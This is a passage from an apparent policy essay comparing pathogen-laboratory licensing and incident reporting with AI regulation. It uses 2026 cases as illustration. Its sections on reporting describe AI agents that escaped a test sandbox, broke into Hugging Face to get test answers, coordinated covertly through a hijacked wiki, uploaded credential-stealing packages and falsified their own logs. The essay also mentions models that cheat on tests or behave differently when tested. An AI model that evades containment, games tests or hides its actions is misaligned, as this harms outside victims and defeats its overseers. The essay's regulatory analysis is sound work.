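| Transfer control | Rules on sharing or publishing weights | Developer publishes a report when it releases a model |
| Inspection | Tests of the model and audits of the company | Yearly audit, plus a licensed evaluator for the largest developers |
| Suspension | An order to stop training, using or releasing a model | Commerce Department orders that last 45 or 90 days |

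The risk group is the hardest part of pathogen licensing to reproduce for AI. Scientists rank pathogens by the harm they do, but there is no agreed scale for AI models, so most proposals use computing power. Regulators can estimate computing power before training starts, but it is a crude substitute because it doesn't directly measure harm. Proposals also set different thresholds. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act.

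A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the threshold, with the same abilities. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that model. The select agent list has a similar weakness.

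The spending tiers leave a gap too. A company counts as a large developer only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. A start-up that spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or have a yearly audit. It is in much the same position as the company that studies West Nile virus with private money.

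Like a laboratory, an AI developer has to prevent both theft and escape, by keeping thieves away from the model weights and stopping a model under test from reaching computers it should not. Vetting staff looks easier, because a frontier developer may need clearance only for the few hundred people who can copy the weights, far fewer than the FBI already vets for access to select agents.

Transfer rules work well when customers use a model on the developer's own servers, because the customers never hold the weights and the developer can cut off their access. But publishing the weights transfers them to everyone at once, and nobody can check the recipients or recall the copies. A licensing law would therefore need a separate decision about publication.

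In a study of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules, unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than announced ones. Surprise visits would also help with an AI company's security, but inspectors would have to keep changing their tests of models, because a developer can train a model to pass any test it knows about. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore want some tests kept secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

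In one respect, suspension would be less harsh for an AI developer than for a Canadian laboratory. The laboratory may lose its collection, but a developer can save a half-trained model and resume training after the delay.

### A developer with a Canadian-style licence

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It has 100,000 chips, and each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so together they do 10²⁰. The run would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, and would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ on the twelfth day.

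Before training, the company describes its data centre, security and research plan, and names a safety officer. The regulator can check all of these. But Canadian law would also require the regulator to decide that the work poses "no undue risk", and nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The best evidence comes from the company's earlier models and small trial runs, and the company holds nearly all of it. The regulator also has to trust the company's stated size for the run, unless the data centre's owner or the chip supplier can confirm it. A company that wanted to avoid licensing could declare 9 × 10²⁵ operations and keep training past the limit.

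The chips look the same before and after a training run passes the threshold, so the regulator learns that this has happened only if someone reports it. Developers also test saved versions of the model during training, and an employee might find that one gives surprisingly good advice on growing viruses. Canada's rule on internal notices covers scientists who intend to make a pathogen more dangerous. An employee who discovers that a model has become more dangerous is closer to a scientist who creates something dangerous by accident, and that case goes to the Minister if the licence does not cover the result.

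But the employee would have to know that the model had moved into a higher class, and AI has no agreed classes. Managers could also disregard the finding. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, Dugway, the army facility that sent the anthrax shipments, ignored internal tests showing that material was still above the permitted level.

On day 40 the company decides to add a large collection of biology papers to the training data. Canada requires holders of high-risk licences to give notice of changes that could affect containment. Adding the papers does not affect the security of the building, so under a similar rule the regulator may never hear about it, even though it could matter more than a broken lock. The American rule on amending a registration would fit better because it covers changes in the work itself.

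After training the model, the company starts to use it internally. A Canadian-style licence would already cover this because it applies to possession, whereas a law about release would not apply until the company released the model to its first customer.

The regulator still cannot be sure what the model can do. A test can show that the model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because users may find better ways of asking, connect it to other software or train it further. Some models may also behave differently when tested. To test properly, the regulator would need a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, which only the company can provide.

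Licensing is also harder to enforce for AI models because their weights can be copied. A Canadian laboratory's inventory should show a missing vial, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original. If the regulator suspends the licence and orders the company to delete the model, it can watch the company delete the known copies but cannot confirm that there are no others.

Licence conditions could close several of these gaps. The regulator could require the company to report its computing use, test the model at fixed points, send in the results and let inspectors test the model directly. But the regulator still could not know in advance what the model would be able to do, so it would have to decide whether to let training start largely by judging the company.

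### How far the analogy holds

A thief who stole a smear of a pathogen could grow more, but that takes skill and equipment, whereas anybody can perfectly copy a file of model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second.

If the developer limited the traffic leaving its secure servers to ten megabits a second, the same theft would take about nine days, and guards would have a much better chance of noticing it. A stolen model of that size also needs expensive chips to run, and governments can track chips more easily than files. These defences work only while the weights are secret. Developers have already published some weights, and a licensing law could only slow the spread of the next generation.

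Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that some abilities appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size. If so, a regulator might approve a training run because tests of smaller models showed no sign of danger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests, and that progress looks smoother with other measures. Even when scores rise smoothly, it is hard to predict from them how much a model could, say, help someone build a weapon.

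Pathogen regulators face the same uncertainty with gain-of-function research, which may produce something more dangerous than expected. They still require containment suited to the worst plausible result, and make scientists stop if something unexpected happens. An AI regulator could similarly require strong security from the first day of a very large training run. Applying the same caution to release is harder, because a company earns nothing from a model it cannot release.

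Pathogen regulators in Canada and the United States each oversee hundreds of organisations, while perhaps a dozen or two companies in the world train frontier models. With so few developers, inspectors could visit each one often, or even be based there permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors are at power plants.

But a regulator with so few licence holders would learn slowly, since it would see few accidents and could not run the kind of randomised trial that would suit Canada's risk group 2 laboratories. Every refusal would also draw national attention. Defra found it awkward to discipline one laboratory it depended on, and a government that relies on a few AI companies for defence or economic growth might find it even harder to discipline them.

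A pathogen regulator can hire people who have done the work it oversees, because microbiologists work in universities, hospitals and government laboratories. This may be harder for an AI regulator, because much of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model is inside the companies that do it. Government AI institutes have begun to build their own expertise, and a regulator could also borrow staff from universities or use outside evaluators.

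The quality of those evaluators then matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to show its independence from the AI industry, and could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately controlled. GAO, Congress's auditor, would report on the evaluators every year. The developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, as in the arrangement that caused the trouble in Gujarat, but the government would license the evaluators. This is better than letting evaluators certify themselves, though the Commerce Department would need its own experts to judge which evaluators deserved a licence.

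### Cost, capture and competition

The direct cost of licensing would be small for the largest companies. The select agent programme budgeted about $96,000 for each registered laboratory in 2016. An AI regulator that spent 100 times as much would spend about $10 million a year on each developer. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the regulator's cost would be at most about 0.3 per cent of the company's AI spending.

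Delay would cost far more. One interviewee for *Catching bugs* had a colleague who expected to wait a year for permission to work with select agents. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost an AI developer $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 days. The developer would find other work for most of them, so the real loss would be smaller, but a long wait could still leave it a generation behind its rivals. A regulator could reduce the delay by licensing the developer once and then approving each large training run by a published deadline.

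Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a more serious objection. Large developers can afford lawyers and safety staff, so strict rules may protect them from smaller rivals. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when the head of a leading company asks for licensing. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would limit licences to the riskiest models partly for this reason. A high threshold protects small firms, but it also means the regulator deals only with the companies best able to influence it.

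Officials could also abuse licensing by stopping a company from working to punish it for its politics. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects this fear, because the executive branch has targeted the company. The draft would make the government go to court first, where the judge would give the department's view no special weight. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could act at once, but its orders would expire, and it would have to justify them at a hearing. The Act seems to strike the better balance if the danger is imminent, since a court case may take longer than copying a model.

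A country with strict licences could also lose developers to countries without them. Laboratories could leave too, though the number of Canadian licences has grown since 2016. But a food company that tests for *Salmonella* cannot easily leave Canada, while an AI company can train a model in one country and serve customers in another. A government could require a licence for any model sold on its territory, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply. It would have little power over a foreign developer that published its model's weights for free.

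### Registration and a duty to notify

A government that finds licensing too burdensome could require only registration, so that it knows who the developers are. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers, but a company would not need approval to join it or to train a model.

A duty to notify, like the one Britain placed on laboratories that worked with unmodified human pathogens, goes further. An AI version could make a developer report the planned size of a run, its location, its security and the tests the developer intended to do. The regulator could ask questions, and stop the run if the answers were bad enough. The main weakness in Britain was that a company could fail to notify, as in Axminster. A run on 100,000 chips would be much harder to hide than a small diagnostic laboratory, because it needs a great deal of electricity and the chips come from very few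 suppliers.

Notification also requires less of the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June blueprint for AI governance because its main obligations depended on unstated prerequisites. Licensing has the same problem, since a permit does little good until officials can tell a safe application from a dangerous one. A few years of notices would help them learn to do that.

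The choice between a duty to notify and licensing matters in practice when officials are unsure. Under a duty to notify, training goes ahead unless the regulator finds a reason to stop it, while under licensing it waits until the regulator is satisfied. The choice hardly matters for ordinary *Salmonella*, because officials are seldom unsure about it, but they would be unsure about nearly every new frontier model.

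## Reporting, independence and self-review in AI oversight

Governments can borrow other parts of pathogen oversight without licensing AI developers, such as requiring developers to report accidents or setting rules for how companies review their own models. An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed how much the existing laws cover.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models were working as agents, carrying out long series of actions without supervision. They exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco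 news site. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, had been in force since January. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing that this incident "did not meet the threshold".

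### What developers must report

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that define a critical safety incident identically.

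The definition has four categories, and three apply only after serious harm. Stolen weights or a loss of control count if they cause death or injury, and a catastrophe counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition would be the hardest for the Hugging Face break-in to meet.

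The table compares two of the state laws with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models and with Canada's rules for laboratories.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act | Canadian laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Same as California | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights | Possible exposure, loss or release |
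| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay | Without delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | Public Health Agency |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymous summary | Yearly report | No routine publication | Yearly analysis that names no laboratory |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | December 2015 |

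A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines for the European duty. Developers have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A separate European duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems, but amendments in July 2026 moved the deadlines for many of the rules on these systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

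Lawmakers wrote the European definition for products with a specific use and never adapted it to general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only computer files might not count. The European Commission's guidelines do count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they bind neither companies nor courts. The reporting duty also may not cover a model that the developer never puts on the European market, such as the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

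### Reports filed so far

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European AI Office. It also reported a case in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, making about 18,000 posts. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the second report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the reporting deadline.

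OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

No report under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. The state's first anonymous summary is due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because the number of reports depends on what developers notice and choose to report as well as on what happens.

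### Lessons from laboratory reports

LawAI points out that under SB 53, a developer often would not have to report that a foreign state had stolen its model's weights. An American laboratory, by contrast, must immediately report the theft of a select agent, even if nobody falls ill.

LawAI does not use laboratory data, but Canada's figures suggest how much a harm-based trigger would leave unreported. At most three of the 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024 led to an infection. A rule covering only infections would therefore have missed nearly all the culture plates opened on an open bench, which are the accidents other laboratories can learn from.

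A very broad trigger would cause problems too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and reports of every such attempt could overwhelm a regulator. LawAI proposes listing observable events that a developer must always report, such as stolen weights, a model that gets around its controls, or a cyberattack by a model. Similarly, laboratory rules do not require a worker who breathes in a spray to calculate the chance of an epidemic before reporting the exposure.

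*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an incident reporting system for AI, based partly on the select agent programme and NIH's rules for genetic engineering. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model is safe enough to release. Any event that weakened a claim in that document, including a near miss, would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then investigate and order changes at every developer with the same weakness.

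The flexible definition would keep up with new risks, but it depends on what the developer claims. A vague safety case contains few claims that an event could weaken, so a developer that wrote one would have little to report. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released models. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, and laboratory rules apply while the work is still inside the lab, so starting reporting at release seems too late.

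Under SB 53, a developer's incident report need only state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether it arose from the company's own use of the model, along with a brief description. California cannot require follow-up reports like Canada's, and LawAI wants the state to have the power to demand records and testimony. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent.

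### Who notices and who investigates

Accidents should be easier to detect in AI development than in pathogen research, because computers can log everything a model does, while a technician who inhales an aerosol leaves no record. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own logs, and outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what had happened on the German wiki. LawAI therefore recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they can't avoid reporting accidents by not looking for them.

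The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but only on terms that OpenAI accepted. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had seen irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A university that investigates a needle injury in its own laboratory has similar control over the account of what happened, but in Canada a government agency reviews the result.

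Aviation keeps the airline, the regulator and the accident investigator separate. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them. Like AI oversight, pathogen oversight mostly lacks a separate investigator, so it is a poor model for AI in this respect.

Punishment may also discourage organisations from reporting incidents. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed its own role, much as the Pirbright Institute reported the breaches for which HSE prosecuted it. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so staying silent would have been risky. The bigger danger is that developers will hide incidents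 with no outside victim. The European rules partly address this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests also protecting those who report from sanctions, as aviation does.

California may soon tighten its AI rules. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and their recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, compulsory outside testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Most of these changes would need new legislation.

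### Safety frameworks as self-review

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks. The reasoning resembles the case for biosafety committees. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state should let them design their own precautions while it checks their claims and gathers evidence for later rules.

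A biosafety committee works within NIH's guidelines, whereas an AI developer writes its own thresholds and precautions and can change them. The committee must also have outside members and post its minutes online. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance, but not to include outsiders on its safety board or publish minutes.

OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, relies on a group of internal safety leaders to advise management, while a committee of the company's board oversees the process and can delay a release. Because the board committee can overrule the chief executive, it has some authority that a biosafety committee may lack. But every member has a duty to a company whose income depends on releasing models, whereas a university can stop a bad experiment and keep its other grants.

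Publishing a framework does let outsiders compare promises with behaviour. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has done this twice with OpenAI. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards its framework required. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on either claim.

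The Sunshine Project did much the same with biosafety committees in the 2000s, when it asked for minutes they were supposed to provide. Both groups could show that paperwork was missing, but not whether the work was dangerous.

Two new California laws could strengthen outside checks on AI. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Experience with private auditors in Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the assessors and auditors will matter a great deal.

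### Two decisions to hold back

In August, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). In September, it shelved the October release of another version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

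Outsiders could confirm that the model did not come out in October and that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. They could not check how badly the first model had failed, whether anyone had argued for releasing it anyway, or whether the successor had improved or had been given easier tests. Minutes like those of a biosafety committee would have helped show whether anyone had argued for release, if they recorded the discussion properly. An evaluator who ran the same tests on both models could have answered the other two questions.

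Anthropic's decision is even harder to check. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

Only Anthropic knows when the run would otherwise have started. A supplier of computing power might see that no very large run was under way, but the public cannot. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the delay set Anthropic back, since the chips could do other work during it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

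The decisions may well have been sincere, and OpenAI's, at least, had an obvious commercial cost. They show that self-review can stop work, which nobody could show about the German committees on security-relevant research. But OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when the problem is fixed, whereas the institute at Fort Detrick needed CDC's permission to resume work after CDC halted it.

### Where the government's AI institutes sit

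The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. In June 2025 the department renamed the centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and announced that it would both test models for national security risks and protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. The UK AI Security Institute is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for growing the British technology industry. In 2025 that department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, so it seeks partnerships with companies whose models its institute tests.

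Both institutes therefore sit in departments with the kind of conflict of interest Defra had when it bought research from Pirbright. The conflict does less damage for now, because neither institute appears to have the power to demand access to a model or stop its release. But they test models by agreement with the developers, which creates a different pressure, since an institute that embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model.

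The conflict would become serious if these bodies gained regulatory powers while remaining in their current departments. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a developer to stop using or releasing a model, so one department would both promote and regulate the industry. None of the AI papers discussed here cites Pirbright, but the British remedy seems to apply. Congress could leave testing and expertise in the Commerce Department and have a body with no duty to promote AI issue the orders.

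It is hard to separate AI oversight fully from industry, because few people understand frontier models and they move between government and industry. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Limits on taking industry jobs soon after leaving a regulator would help, but they would also make it harder for regulators to recruit.

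The government is a major customer too. In 2026 the Defense Department excluded Anthropic's products from parts of its supply chain after the company refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, and LawAI reports that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The worry with Defra was that a customer would go easy on a supplier, but this case suggests that a customer with regulatory powers might also use them to win an unrelated dispute.

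### Enforcement under general law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without an AI statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

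The FTC has power over unfair or deceptive practices. This makes published safety frameworks more useful, because a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. However, a company can reduce this legal risk by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to have a framework, but it largely lets them decide how ambitious the framework is.

General law has worked for British pathogen laboratories, where HSE relies partly on ordinary workplace rules. But HSE also has specialist inspectors and receives notice before much of the work begins. The FTC receives no such notice and opened its investigation only after the incidents. It has an advantage over the Commerce Department because it does not promote the AI industry. However, its independence from the White House is doubtful, since President Trump dismissed two of its commissioners in 2025.

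Maximum fines under the new AI laws vary widely. California's is $1 million per violation. A developer paying $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips would spend that much in about five hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a training run. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could mean $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

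### Grants, public computers and data

Much American pathogen oversight works through research grants. A government could likewise attach safety conditions to AI grants and to the use of public computing. California is planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and a state agency must send the legislature a framework for it by 1 January 2027.

Conditions on CalCompute would miss most of the risk, because they would bind university researchers and perhaps some start-ups, while the largest developers train their models on computers that they own or rent with private money. Oversight in biology also misses private work, but it covers most universities, whereas nearly all frontier AI work is private and would not be covered.

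Conditions might work better if they applied to the data that biological AI models learn from. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels for new pathogen data, named after biosafety levels. Most data would carry no restrictions. The top level would include data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, and approved scientists could work with the most sensitive data only inside secure computing environments.

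The proposal has some experimental support. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, made it noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. But Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, got better at predicting human viruses after some of the researchers who made the proposal gave it the viral data its developers had left out. So withholding data protects only as long as nobody else can obtain it.

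Public funders could require their grantees to apply these levels to new data. Bloomfield and colleagues do not think that would be enough, because past rules applied only to government-funded researchers, and they think self-regulation alone is probably inappropriate here. A law would be needed to cover a company that uses its investors' money to measure how mutations change a virus.
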